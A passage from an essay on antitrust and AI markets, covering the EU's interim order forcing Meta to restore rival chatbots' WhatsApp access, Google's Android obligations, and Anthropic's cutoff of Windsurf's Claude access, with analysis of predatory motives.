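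On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) explains that WhatsApp appeared to dominate consumer messaging in Europe, and that Meta appeared to be abusing that position by refusing access to something it had opened to others. The order is temporary and doesn't decide whether Meta broke the law. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual revenue.

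The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. One reason it could use the power here is that Meta had withdrawn access it had already granted. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a firm that has never shared its infrastructure usually has to share it only if competitors can't manage without it. The standard is lower for a firm that voluntarily opened its infrastructure and then closed it.

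Meta defended the ban by telling Reuters that chatbots had strained systems that were never designed for them (*Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). After the Commission's order, it complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would now get a product for free that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). It also argued that AI companies don't need WhatsApp to reach their users.

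The first defence is plausible, since people can exchange far more messages with a chatbot than with an airline or a shop. But Meta could have limited the number of messages from any business. Instead, it banned a type of business that competed with its own product. Its offer to let the assistants back in for a fee also suggests that WhatsApp could handle the traffic at some price. Only Meta's records could show whether the fee was close to the cost of that traffic. The complaint about free use is a fair argument for charging something, but it doesn't explain why Meta began with a complete ban.

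Meta's last argument matters more for the payoff explanation. The rivals left WhatsApp but stayed in the market, and ChatGPT has its own app. Meta could therefore gain only the people who would use an assistant inside WhatsApp but wouldn't open another app. For a small company that reaches most of its users through messaging, losing WhatsApp could be much closer to going out of business, and Ribera warned that some companies might have to leave the market.

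Even a small gain may have been enough to motivate Meta, because excluding rivals cost it so little. Unlike a firm that starts a price war, Meta could expect to remove the other assistants from WhatsApp on a date it chose without selling anything at a loss. Definitions of predation that require a sacrifice of profit would not cover this conduct. The main risk was that a regulator would intervene, and Meta replaced its ban with a fee after the Commission sent its objections. This fits the payoff explanation, which predicts that Meta would change its behaviour when exclusion became riskier, but a company that really was worried about traffic might have done the same.

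Meta was also dominant in only one of the two markets involved. It controlled the messaging app, but its assistant was competing with ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. Meta may have wanted WhatsApp's users to itself, or feared that they would get used to ChatGPT there and later leave Meta's products. Ribera suspects the first motive, saying Meta seems to want to use WhatsApp's reach to shut out rivals. Either motive would have led to the same ban. Meta had new business at stake too. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports that a few days before the order, Meta had launched an AI agent that answers customers for companies that use WhatsApp.

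The Italian authority closed its case in June because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp across Europe in July. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. On 20 October, the Commission published its full decision, rejecting Meta's arguments about technical strain, the fee and the need for access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation has no deadline, but the temporary order will expire in June 2029 at the latest.

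Google faces similar demands over Android, its phone operating system. In July 2026, the Commission ordered it to give competing assistants features that its own assistant, Gemini, already has, such as voice activation. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed. The order is weaker evidence that Google tried to remove rivals, because the Commission used a different law that lets it set rules for large platforms without proving that they have abused their position.

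### Cutting off access to a model

AI developers can also refuse to sell to a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding tools. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers.

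Anthropic seems to have cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it objected to supplying OpenAI, its largest rival at the time, which planned to buy Windsurf. The purchase fell through in July, and Anthropic restored access after another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead. Windsurf was much weaker than Anthropic, and many of its customers wanted Claude. It also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, so Anthropic had something to gain if it failed. But Cognition made coding tools too, so Anthropic had no reason to restore access if it mainly wanted fewer competitors for Claude Code. Its behavior looks closer to a fear of helping a stronger company than to an attempt to eliminate a weak one.

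### Why the motive is hard to see

The Windsurf case is unusually informative because only the expected owner changed, and Anthropic's behaviour changed with it. The price war offers no such comparison. GPT-6 Sol's prices of $2 and $10 are consistent with OpenAI passing on lower costs, answering DeepSeek, winning back customers or hoping to exhaust Anthropic. Anthropic is still in the market, so nobody can yet check whether OpenAI would raise its prices after Anthropic left.

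Regulators can look for evidence of intent in a company's files, as they did with AKZO and with General Foods' campaign against Folger coffee. But documents can mislead, since managers talk about crushing the competition when they are only planning a better product. *Brooke Group* shows that such talk may carry little weight in an American court. And if a company's prices cover its costs, regulators may never examine its files.
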